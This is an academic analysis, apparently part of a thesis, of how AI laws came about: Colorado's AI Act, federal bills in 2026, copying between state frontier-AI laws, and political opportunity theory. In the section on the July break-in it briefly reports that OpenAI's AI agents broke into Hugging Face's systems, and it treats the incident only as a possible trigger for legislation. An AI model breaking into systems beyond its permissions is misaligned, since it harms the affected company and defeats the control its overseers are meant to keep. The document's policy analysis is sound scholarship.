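Lobbyists in Colorado register whether each client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) collects the 2024 filings, in which Consumer Reports is the only client registered in support. The US Chamber of Commerce, several local chambers and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill. Google, Microsoft and Salesforce wanted to amend it. The filings list positions and dates but not spending, so they cannot show which side spent more.

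Unions also opposed the bill. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a teachers' union and a Teamsters local registered as opponents in April, then changed their positions to "amending" or "monitoring" in the last days before the bill passed on 8 May. The AFL-CIO's representative testified against it in a House committee, according to the Colorado General Assembly (2024).

Legislators therefore passed a bill that had one registered supporter and opponents among both business and labour. This is hard to reconcile with Stigler's theory, although the bill's content is easier to reconcile with it. Legislators adopted nine amendments in four weeks, and a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* recalled that the main criticism at the time was that the bill was very friendly to business. According to the lawyer, start-ups and venture capital investors turned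 against it only after it had passed. Technology companies later complained that legislators had left them out in 2024. That may be true of smaller firms, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon all had lobbyists registered on the bill by 19 April.

One of two Colorado Sun reporters interviewed in *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) said that 127 groups were paying lobbyists by the special session of August 2025. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader and the law's original sponsor, offered a bill that cut some reporting duties and changed who would be liable for harm. Unions, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and consumer groups backed it (Colorado Politics, 2025). A rival House bill, which the reporters linked to smaller technology firms and the governor's office, would have removed most of the law's requirements and relied on existing consumer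 and anti-discrimination law.

Consumer groups, unions and the smaller firms reached a tentative deal on the Sunday night. The largest companies said the negotiators had shut them out. The deal collapsed on Monday, mainly over liability. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* traces the breakdown to Rodriguez's bill, which made developers and users of AI jointly liable for violations, and to Rodriguez's removal of the exceptions that would have protected some of them. By then technology companies preferred the original law to the amended one and were asking only for a delay. Legislators removed everything from Rodriguez's bill except the postponement to June 2026. Governor Polis signed it on 28 August, a week after its introduction (FastDemocracy, 2025).

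*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) treated the delay as a victory for industry, which gained another session to weaken the law. The companies did ask for a delay and got one, which is better evidence of their influence than the number of lobbyists. But the reporters emphasised that the industry was divided, with every firm wanting something different, and thought this was why the negotiations failed. Rodriguez also had his own reason for a delay, having found that he did not know how widely state agencies used AI. Two organised camps that could each block the other would also have produced a delay, as Wilson's scheme predicts.

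In the autumn Polis convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates. The legislature adopted the group's framework largely intact in May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, the risk-management programme and the annual impact assessment, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). It keeps or adds duties to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review. It also removes a legal defence that the old law gave to companies with good internal testing, and it voids contracts that shift liability for a company's own discrimination to someone else.

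At the Senate committee hearing on 5 May, 12 witnesses supported the bill, 10 wanted to amend it, one was neutral and none opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The supporters included the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association. Those seeking amendments included the state Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports, which had been the only registered supporter of the 2024 bill. A group's position on a bill depends on the alternative, so it is an uncertain guide to what the group wants.

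Business groups claimed the rewrite as a win. *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (Axios, 2026) lists it among several and reports that the state chamber defeated 13 of the 15 bills it opposed that year. Most bills fail anyway, so that figure alone is weak evidence of the chamber's influence. The article also mentions a budget shortfall and a worrying report on the state's economy, and notes that the same legislature tightened rules on ride-sharing companies and made it easier to form a union.

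The main rival explanation is the court challenge to the old law by Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026) reports that the sponsors said repeal would make the case moot. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the attorney general also promised not to enforce the old law that summer. But xAI sued in 2026, after the working group had begun, so the lawsuit may have helped the replacement pass but cannot explain why the state started work on one.

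Companies kept lobbying after the vote. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked the attorney general to leave at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect. The Chamber also acknowledged that the latest draft included changes it had sought (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

The interest explanation fits 2026 much better than 2024. A law that imposes real costs on organised firms, over their objections and without organised beneficiaries, counts against Stigler's theory, and the original Act came close to being such a law. A defender could reply that industry got its way in the end. That reply needs a deadline for industry to weaken the law, because otherwise a defender could dismiss any law that firms dislike as one they have not yet managed to weaken.

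### The July break-in and the bills in Congress

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard definition of a focusing event in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or suggest that worse harm is possible, to a particular place or community. The public and officials must learn of it at about the same time, which makes it harder for those who benefit from existing policy to control the story. The event gives groups that want change an argument and new supporters.

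Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters affected policy most when organised groups were ready to use them. For example, Congress had argued over oil-spill law for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Birkland also wrote of "potential" focusing events, which researchers can identify from their features at the time. If researchers instead called an event "focusing" only when a policy had followed, the theory would be circular.

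In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news was sudden and reached everyone at once. But only one company was directly harmed, and a Los Angeles Times column, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), complained that people were mostly treating the break-in as a mistake to learn from. The break-in qualifies as a potential focusing event mainly because it suggested that worse could happen.

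The response looks less impressive when each measure is traced to its earliest dated document than when the measures are listed in order. The news broke in the week of 20 July. On 23 July members of Congress introduced two bills on advanced AI, and more proposals followed in September. The White House Accord came at the end of that month, and by early December three major federal proposals were pending.

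| Measure | Earliest dated document | Relation to the July news | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, source of the FRONTIER Act | Draft released 4 June | Seven weeks before | Hendrix |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Same week | Roll Call |
| Ban on "superintelligence" (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 September | After | WLRN |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | After; sponsors cited the break-in | WLRN |
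| White House Accord | Signed 29 September | After | Mondaq |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Week of 4 December | After | Hashim and colleagues |

The break-in cannot have produced the FRONTIER Act, because Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released its contents in a 269-page draft on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that day. The four other members who backed the draft in June co-sponsored the bill in July. The news may have hurried the sponsors, since a blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. But a bill with six sponsors from both parties was probably close to ready when the news broke. The same is likely of the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down. Sponsors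 from both parties introduced it on the same day, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported, though no earlier text establishes when they wrote it.

An earlier event could also account for much of the activity. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dated the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The change was most noticeable in the statements and actions of Trump administration officials, who had dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months. Incidents and bills may also have a common cause, since more capable models make incidents more likely and give legislators more reason to worry. If so, bills would have increased even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

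The September proposals are more plausibly responses to events. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency develop ways to track and control AI agents, named the break-in as an example of the danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts required binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). On the same day, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Birkland's theory predicts this kind of mobilisation. But people who already wanted a policy can easily cite an event to support it, and other September news could also have prompted the proposals. An Anthropic researcher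 had resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and the company's chief executive had published an essay calling for slower development.

In October, Senator Adam Schiff based his case for federal oversight on the profit motive and global competition, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He introduced the MONITOR Act in December, but his argument applied equally in June. The federal bills also changed. The June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, whereas none of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan outlined the revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, so the election, rather than the incidents, may explain the change.

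The Accord is the only measure in the table that anyone has adopted. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax, and fifteen days later six companies signed commitments that he described as "morally binding". The summer's incidents and the executives' appeals may have influenced when the Accord was signed. They explain less about why it was voluntary, an approach the president had long preferred.

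The absence of a statute by December is weak evidence against Birkland's theory, which mostly concerns what officials pay attention to, and the oil-spill law took 17 months. The evidence against the theory would be stronger if sponsors had been introducing similar bills at the same rate before July, or if bills had advanced no further than they would have otherwise. The signs on the second point are unfavorable to the theory. The House Science Committee approved its share of the Obernolte–Trahan package in July, but no part of it had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

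### Sponsors, strategy and shared beliefs

Saxena also reports a good example of individual strategy. As one bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have stalled it. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Those who emphasise agency, meaning what particular people chose to do, accept that structure limits the possible outcomes. They argue that several usually remain, and that sponsors, tactics and framing determine which one occurs.

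Obernolte is unusually well qualified. He has a graduate degree in AI and founded a video game company, and Trump has endorsed him several times. According to the Los Angeles Times column, he had a better chance than anyone of passing a federal law, but he had pushed for one for several years without success. His skills did not change in 2026, so they cannot explain why his effort went further that year. The decision to split the bill might explain it.

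Rodriguez is a similar case. He sponsored Colorado's 2024 law, the 2025 bill that ended up delaying it and the 2026 law that replaced it. His position as majority leader helps explain why his bills advanced and rival ones did not. Something else must explain why the three results differed, possibly a change in his approach. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he said that year that he had been "a little bit ahead of my time" with the first law, and he brought more of the affected groups into the negotiations for its replacement.

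Polis's signature in 2024 is the strongest evidence that an individual's decision mattered in Colorado. Polis, who had made a fortune from internet businesses, signed the bill reluctantly, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025). He could realistically have vetoed it, since he vetoed other regulations on technology companies the following year. A veto would have left Colorado with no law to delay or replace in 2025 and 2026. Party control and lobbying did not determine the outcome in advance, and a governor who weighed the same pressures slightly differently could have stopped the bill.

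The effect of framing is harder to assess. Rodriguez's 2025 bill was called the "AI Sunshine Act", and the ACLU promoted it as cutting red tape while calling the rival proposal the "Big Tech Immunity Act". Despite these labels, the bill lost its substance within days. The 2026 law refers to "automated decision-making technology" instead of artificial intelligence, but it also has weaker duties, so nobody can tell how much the new wording helped. To show that framing mattered, a researcher would need a case where the wording changed but the provisions did not, or testimony from legislators that the new description persuaded them.

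The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed from the late 1980s, emphasizes shared ideas. It groups participants in a policy field by belief instead of by employer, so a coalition may include officials, companies, researchers and campaigners. Their deepest beliefs, such as how far the state should intervene in markets, hardly ever change. Beliefs about the policy field itself hold a coalition together and change slowly. Views on the details of implementation change most easily, and compromise usually happens there. According to the framework, coalitions stay stable for a decade or more, and major change follows outside shocks or gradual learning.

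Lake's *What Survives Legalisation?* (2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the framework to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. Lake coded the beliefs expressed in the submissions, grouped similar ones with a clustering method and compared them with the AI Act of 2024. The groups cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Beliefs that respondents had expressed as workable rules, for example on oversight or administrative responsibility, were more visible in the Act than broad ethical claims or arguments about Europe's technological strategy. Lake argues that this is because EU lawmaking filters out whatever officials cannot turn into an enforceable duty.

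The camps did not follow organisational lines, which is a problem for a simple story of industry against civil society. But Lake explicitly does not use the framework to explain who influenced the law, and the evidence could not support that use. If a submission matches the final text, it may have persuaded someone, or the Commission may already have held the same view. Two snapshots four years apart also cannot show whether coalitions were stable or whether anyone learned anything. If Lake's filtering account is right, it favours explanations based on structure over those based on ideas, because the legal form of an EU regulation determined what entered the law.

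Colorado offers a small test of the framework's claim about stability. The state's unions opposed the 2024 bill, then backed Rodriguez's version in 2025, and two labour representatives asked for changes to the 2026 replacement. The three positions fit the framework if the unions wanted strong protection against automated decisions throughout and thought the first bill too weak. They would count against it if the unions had changed their minds about whether the state should regulate at all. The lobbying register does not show which is true, but the unions' written testimony might.

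| Explanation | What it predicts | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Interests, in Stigler's version | Firms with much at stake obtain the rules they want, or weaken the others by a stated date | A costly law that survives the united opposition of organised firms and has no organised beneficiaries |
| Interests, in Wilson's version | The distribution of costs and benefits, assessed beforehand, determines who organises and whether the result is easy passage, deadlock or a need for an entrepreneur | Easy passage of a law with concentrated costs and thinly spread benefits, without an entrepreneur or a scandal |
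| Focusing events | After a sudden, visible harm, attention and proposals rise above their earlier trend, most of all where organised groups are ready | The same proposals, sponsors and pace before the event as after it |
| Individuals and strategy | Outcomes change when a particular person decides differently or changes tactics while conditions stay the same | The same outcome whoever holds the post and whatever tactics they use |
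| Advocacy coalitions | Alliances follow shared beliefs and last for years; compromise occurs on details | Groups that regularly reverse their basic beliefs about the policy when their short-term interests change |

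## Explanations from copying and competition between governments

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's choice changes whether, when or in what form another adopts a policy. Explaining New York's RAISE Act by diffusion means claiming that New York would have acted differently if California had not enacted SB 53 three months earlier. The explanation also has to identify how California's choice influenced New York, because a policy can spread in several ways.

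### Four ways a policy can spread

Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four mechanisms in a 2008 study of how smoking restrictions spread among American cities. One is learning, in which officials look at what a policy did elsewhere and adopt it if it worked. Learning takes time, since the first law must produce results before anyone can study them. If officials are learning, hearings and staff reports should discuss those results, and laws that disappointed should spread less than laws that succeeded.

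Governments may also compete for business. A state may weaken a rule to keep companies that could move somewhere with looser rules, or match a rival's rule so its own firms are not at a disadvantage. If so, officials will talk about relocation, jobs and compliance costs, and compare their state with economic rivals, which need not be neighbours.

A stronger government can put pressure on a weaker one through grant conditions, trade terms or lawsuits. If this pressure explains a decision, the threat should come before it, and governments that the stronger one cannot hurt should respond less. The executive order of December 2025 applied this kind of pressure by denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI rules, though its purpose was to discourage state laws.

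In the fourth mechanism, imitation, a government adopts a policy because respected governments have it. Shipan and Volden distinguish this from learning by whether a government focuses on the policy itself or on who adopted it. Imitators may act before any results exist, cite the other government's standing instead of its experience with the policy, and copy provisions that make little sense locally.

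### Why similar laws do not prove copying

Two governments can pass similar laws because the same thing happened to both. In 2025, for example, every American state faced more capable AI models and the same attempts in Congress to override state AI laws.

They may also draw on the same earlier document. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this threshold mirrors Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, so the shared number does not prove that the states copied one another. New York's legislators had used 10^26 in their own version of the RAISE Act, alongside a test of $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations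 (RAISE Act)* (2026).

The main duty in these laws, to publish a safety framework, also has a common source. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces it to policies that companies wrote for themselves, beginning with Anthropic's in September 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The paper also describes governments elsewhere as independently reaching conclusions similar to China's, but that claim is hard to defend because those governments could all read the same company policies.

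When governments copy one another, other explanations lose some of their support because the adoptions are not independent cases. Francis Galton raised this problem in the 1880s, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented statistics on marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton objected that some societies might have inherited or borrowed their customs from a common source, so that Tylor had counted one case many times. The same objection applies to citing three Democratic states with frontier-AI laws as three confirmations that Democratic control produces such laws. A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them. Three laws with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent laws.

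Nobody has measured r for AI laws, and its value will depend on the question being studied. It is probably higher for national AI strategies than for state laws. *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal…* (Ulnicane, 2022) notes that many countries published their strategies at about the same time and learned a lot from one another, which led to some convergence.

### California, New York and Illinois compared

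Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his September 2025 signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the stricter RAISE Act, which was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision.

Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 "nearly verbatim", according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, then won back some of their provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents in place of California's 15 days. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models.

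The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York text is the January 2026 bill that rewrote the state's law, and the Illinois text is the version of SB 315 that the state Senate passed.

| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, rewritten | Illinois SB 315, Senate version |
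|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Safety framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
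| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

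The ten topics appear in the same order in all three, and the definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word. The strongest sign of copying in New York is a trivial passage in the opening findings. California's legislators wrote that the benefits of AI include "advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and prevention, and climate science". New York's bill has the same list, except that it ends with "climate modeling". Someone writing about New York from scratch would be unlikely to choose wildfires. A peculiar detail with no legal function is better evidence of copying than a sensible one, which separate drafters might well choose independently.

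Illinois's drafters combined the two earlier laws. They used California's word "approaches" and its whistleblower section. They took the 72-hour deadline and the ownership statement from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The deadline runs from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and the ownership statement requires each large developer to name a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact.

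Comparing the texts also corrects some second-hand accounts. Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going beyond California by giving whistleblowers monthly updates and directors quarterly summaries, but California's statute already required both. A comparison of final texts alone would miss two earlier drafts. The yearly audit is new as law, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had written annual third-party audits into SB 53 in 2025, to start in 2030. They were gone by the time Newsom signed the bill. Illinois legislators may have taken the idea from that draft or had it independently. The other draft is an earlier Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), which was closer to California's law than SB 315 is. Like SB 53, it provided for a consortium and for a state department to review the definitions.

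### What moved the text from state to state

Shared wording can show that drafters copied and, with dates, who copied from whom, but not why they copied or whether the copying state would have legislated anyway. New York's legislature passed its bill before SB 53 became law, so SB 53's enactment cannot explain that vote, though it does explain much of the final text. It may also explain Governor Hochul's signature, if she would have vetoed the stricter bill and California's law gave her a milder one to propose instead. Negotiations nearly deadlocked over her proposal, but there is no direct evidence that she was ready to veto the bill.

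The dates nearly rule out learning from the results of earlier laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act before California's SB 53 had taken effect. When Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months, New York's had not yet taken effect, and California's first official report on safety incidents was not due until January 2027. Illinois legislators could have learned the political lesson that such a law could pass and that companies would tolerate it, but little about whether it makes AI safer.

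Business interests are better documented. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued for uniform state laws so that companies would know what to expect, and that they won changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to write their own safety laws.

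This is lobbying that uses California's law as an argument, which differs from competition between states to attract companies. New York's law applies to any frontier model that developers deploy or operate in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. Both later states also ended up with stricter laws than California, whereas we would expect states competing for business to match or undercut California's law.

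Federal pressure could have indirectly encouraged the states to pass similar laws. MultiState (2025) suggested in October that aligned laws in two large states might better withstand a federal override. This explanation is plausible, and legal advice to either governor might confirm it, but Hochul's public statement only blamed the federal government for failing to act.

Hochul also said that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. This wording suggests imitation, but an official who only wanted to satisfy industry could use it too. Public statements are likely to understate copying, because politicians prefer to be seen as leading. On the day she signed, Hochul also wrote that New York was "setting the national standard". The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill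 Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways the act goes beyond California's law.

The statements from Illinois are less useful for explaining why legislators copied other laws. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the other two laws, which confirms the copying. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, Senator Edly-Allen, the sponsor, argued that power must come with "wisdom, transparency and responsibility". That is a reason to regulate, but it would apply equally to a bill written from scratch.

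State laws may resemble each other because one organisation took the same draft to several states, even if no legislator read another state's law. The California Legislature's Senate analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Witness lists, drafting files and emails could show whether an organisation brought a draft used elsewhere to Illinois.

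### Comparing pairs of states

Statistical studies of diffusion can cover all the states. Some use a dyadic model, in which each observation is a pair of states in a given year. The fifty states form 2,450 ordered pairs, since Ohio following Texas is a different event from Texas following Ohio. The outcome is 1 if the first state adopts a policy that the second already has, and 0 if it does not. A common form of the model is:

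log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bX + cZ + dW

Here p is the probability that the first state follows the second in that year. X is features of the possible follower, such as its wealth, Z is features of the possible leader, such as how well its policy worked, and W is relations between the two, such as a shared border. The model's advantage is that it can separate some mechanisms. If states learn from one another, they should follow leaders whose policies succeeded, so the coefficient c on success should be positive. Volden (2006) found this pattern in children's health insurance programmes.

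*Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), in the *International Journal of Public Administration*, combined a dyadic model with an analysis of legislation on AI security problems in state government, including data breaches, biased algorithms and attacks on AI systems. Adoption was associated with economic capacity and institutional professionalism, but not with geographic proximity. States were also inconsistent in which security problems they addressed.

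The frontier-AI laws fit the result on distance, since California, New York and Illinois share no borders. But distance is a poor measure of influence in this field, because AI companies sell nationally and legislators can read any state's bills online. The result is therefore evidence against influence between neighbours, but not against other kinds of influence. The interpretation of the results on capacity and professionalism depends on which states' capacity and professionalism matter. If rich states with well-staffed legislatures adopt more often whatever other states do, the finding supports a structural explanation, consistent with the link between professionalism and the number of AI bills introduced. It supports diffusion only if states follow leaders that are rich and professional, or that are similar to themselves.

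Dyadic models are also biased toward finding copying. When Illinois adopted its law, it counted in the data as a follower of both California and New York, and it would have even if its legislators had never heard of either state's law. The same decision appears in several rows, so the rows are not independent, and a researcher who ignores this will overstate how certain the results are.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares official lists of the AI systems that governments use. Das and Guha recorded which of 23 kinds of information each list asks for, and measured the similarity of two lists as the number of items both ask for divided by the number that at least one asks for. They then tested whether lists created within two years of each other were more alike than lists created further apart. To find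 out how large a difference chance could produce, they shuffled the dates among the lists while leaving the similarities unchanged, which accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a list. They found no significant convergence, and note that even a positive result would not have identified a mechanism. Identifying one takes evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical help, a shared professional network or officials' accounts of their design choices.

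### European ideas in Nordic policy

Interviews can supply some of that evidence. For *Discursive framing and organizational venues* (2023), Frans af Malmborg and Jarle Trondal analysed policy documents and interviewed policymakers to study how far ideas from the EU had shaped AI policy in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden. Norway and Iceland are outside the EU but closely tied to it.

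Af Malmborg and Trondal hypothesised that EU-level ideas would influence national policymakers and lead to national adoption. They also hypothesised that existing organisational capacity would both limit and enable policymakers, so that countries with more capacity would adopt more. Polcumpally (2023), summarising their study, reports support for both hypotheses. National documents began to cite EU frameworks in 2018. The European Commission worked mainly by framing, which means defining the problem and the sensible responses, rather than by issuing orders. But the countries took up the EU's ideas to different degrees, which af Malmborg and Trondal attribute to differences in organisational capacity.

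Polcumpally presents the work as a study of the AI Act's influence, but the Commission did not propose the Act until April 2021, so documents from 2018 can only reflect the Commission's earlier strategy. Whether countries outside Europe later copied the Act is a separate question. Most of the policies were also strategies, which are far easier for a government to adopt than statutes.

The first hypothesis is easy to satisfy, because a government that cites an EU framework has read it but might have chosen the same policy anyway. All five countries were exposed to the Commission's ideas, so there was no unexposed country for comparison. Influence may also have run the other way, because member states helped shape the EU's position. Polcumpally notes that private companies did most to shape Finland's national policy. The second hypothesis predicts a correlation, which five countries are too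 few to establish. The study is more persuasive on a narrower point, that a government can adopt another's language about AI but use it differently.

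## Making an explanation refutable

A researcher could attribute the passage of California's SB 53 to a favourable political environment and cite the passage as evidence that the environment was favourable. If Governor Newsom had vetoed the bill, as he vetoed SB 1047, the researcher could have blamed an unfavourable environment. No result could count against this explanation, so its fit with the actual result is very weak evidence for it. Scholars of protest have debated since the 1990s whether political opportunity theory has this defect.

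### The charge against political opportunity

Gamson and Meyer (1996), who used the concept of political opportunity themselves, warned in *Framing political opportunity* that it was turning into a "sponge" that absorbed institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy changes alike. They feared it would become a "fudge factor" that explains so much that it explains nothing. They thought part of the problem was that researchers used the concept for different purposes and defined it to suit each one.

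Goodwin and Jasper (1999), in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*, turned the warning into a dilemma. If "political opportunity" covers anything that affects people's chance to act together, the claim that movements need opportunities is true by definition, because a movement consists of people acting together. If the term covers only a short list of political conditions, the claim could be false, but the list fails to account for actual movements.

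Their evidence that short lists fail came from the 1996 book in which McAdam set out his four dimensions, including open institutions and repression. Other contributors to the book needed more factors. Anthony Oberschall, explaining the 1989 revolts in Eastern Europe, added the legitimacy of the state, the international setting and several short-term events. Dieter Rucht added the state's capacity to carry out policy. A separate study of the American movement against intervention in Central America counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the movement had formed to oppose his policies there.

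Goodwin and Jasper also objected that the list mixed conditions with choices. "Repression" covered both a state's physical capacity to suppress protest and its decision to do so. The American federal government has far more of this capacity than it had a century ago, yet it is less likely to send troops against strikers. Researchers explaining AI laws can easily make the same mistake. If they count both a legislature's rules, which are a condition, and a governor's willingness to sign, which is a choice, as "openness", they will classify every system that produced a signed bill as open.

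Koopmans pointed to a different symptom in *The Missing Link Between Structure and Agency*. Repression or a left-wing government increases protest in some studies and reduces it in others. Koopmans thought that more exact definitions would remove some of these contradictions, but that the rest would remain because the theory does not specify how a structure changes what people do.

Koopmans proposed a mechanism from evolutionary biology, in which campaigners try many tactics, most attempts fail, and the environment determines which survive. Results can then follow opportunities that nobody recognised. In Sidney Tarrow's definition, opportunities work by changing people's expectations of success. Evidence that California's advocates were no more hopeful in 2025 than in 2024 would therefore count against Tarrow's mechanism but not Koopmans's. Koopmans acknowledged, though, that evolutionary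 theory explains past events far better than it predicts future ones, so it does not make the testing problem any easier.

### Tarrow's answer, and a test

Tarrow (1999), in *Paradigm Warriors*, accused Goodwin and Jasper of attacking a caricature. They had quoted Tarrow's statement that people join movements in response to political opportunities. Eight pages earlier in the same book, Tarrow had also named familiar forms of protest, social networks and shared cultural understandings as ingredients. Tarrow argued that most theorists of this school combined structural, cultural and accidental factors.

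That is a good answer to the charge that the theory ignores culture but a poor one to the charge of looseness, since an explanation with four ingredients can be repaired in four places when it fails. Tarrow recognised the danger. The reply includes a mock account of the 1994 Chiapas uprising in Mexico as an example of bad explanation, and one of the account's faults is that it defines opportunity so broadly that any political change would qualify after the event. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what a sound explanation would need but disagreed about how much published work met that standard.

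Goodwin and Jasper later edited *Contention in Context* (2012), which examined more than fifty cases of protest and found that political opportunities helped to explain some but not others. This weakens the charge that the theory is irrefutable, because a researcher who fixes what counts as an opportunity can find that there was none.

Meyer and Minkoff had meanwhile answered the critics with statistics. Using 31 yearly observations of the American civil rights movement, from 1955 to 1985, they examined how far the conclusions depended on the definition of opportunity and on the outcome. They studied three outcomes: the number of protest events, the number of new civil rights organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights, their measure of policy.

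Meyer and Minkoff built two models. One used formal changes in politics, measured in the same year as the outcome. These included the period after the civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965, Black voter registration, civil rights spending, and whether it was an election year. The other used signals that an alert activist could notice, mostly measured a year earlier, such as the number of Black members of Congress, favourable Supreme Court rulings, press coverage, and whether the president's State of the Union address mentioned civil rights positively. Both models included the president's party, the size of the Democratic majority in the House, and the number of close congressional races. Meyer and Minkoff ran each model with only the variables specific to civil rights, then with only the general ones, then with all of them. With three outcomes, that made 18 regressions.

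The findings depended on whether the definition was narrow or broad. When the formal model contained only civil rights variables, protest seemed to fall after 1965 and to rise with Black voter registration, but both effects disappeared once the general variables were added. In the signal model, the size of the Democratic majority had no detectable effect on protest when only the general variables were included, but it had a clear positive effect in the full model.

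The choice of outcome mattered more, as the main effects in the full models show.

| Outcome | Formal changes | Visible signals |
|---|---|---|
| Protest events | More under a Democratic president; fewer as civil rights spending rose | More with a larger Democratic majority; fewer as the number of Black members of Congress rose |
| New organisations | More under a Democratic president and in presidential election years | More under a Democratic president and after press coverage; fewer after protests, increases in spending, presidential attention and close congressional races |
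| Spending on the Commission on Civil Rights | Higher after 1965, under a Democratic president and with more protest | No detectable effect |

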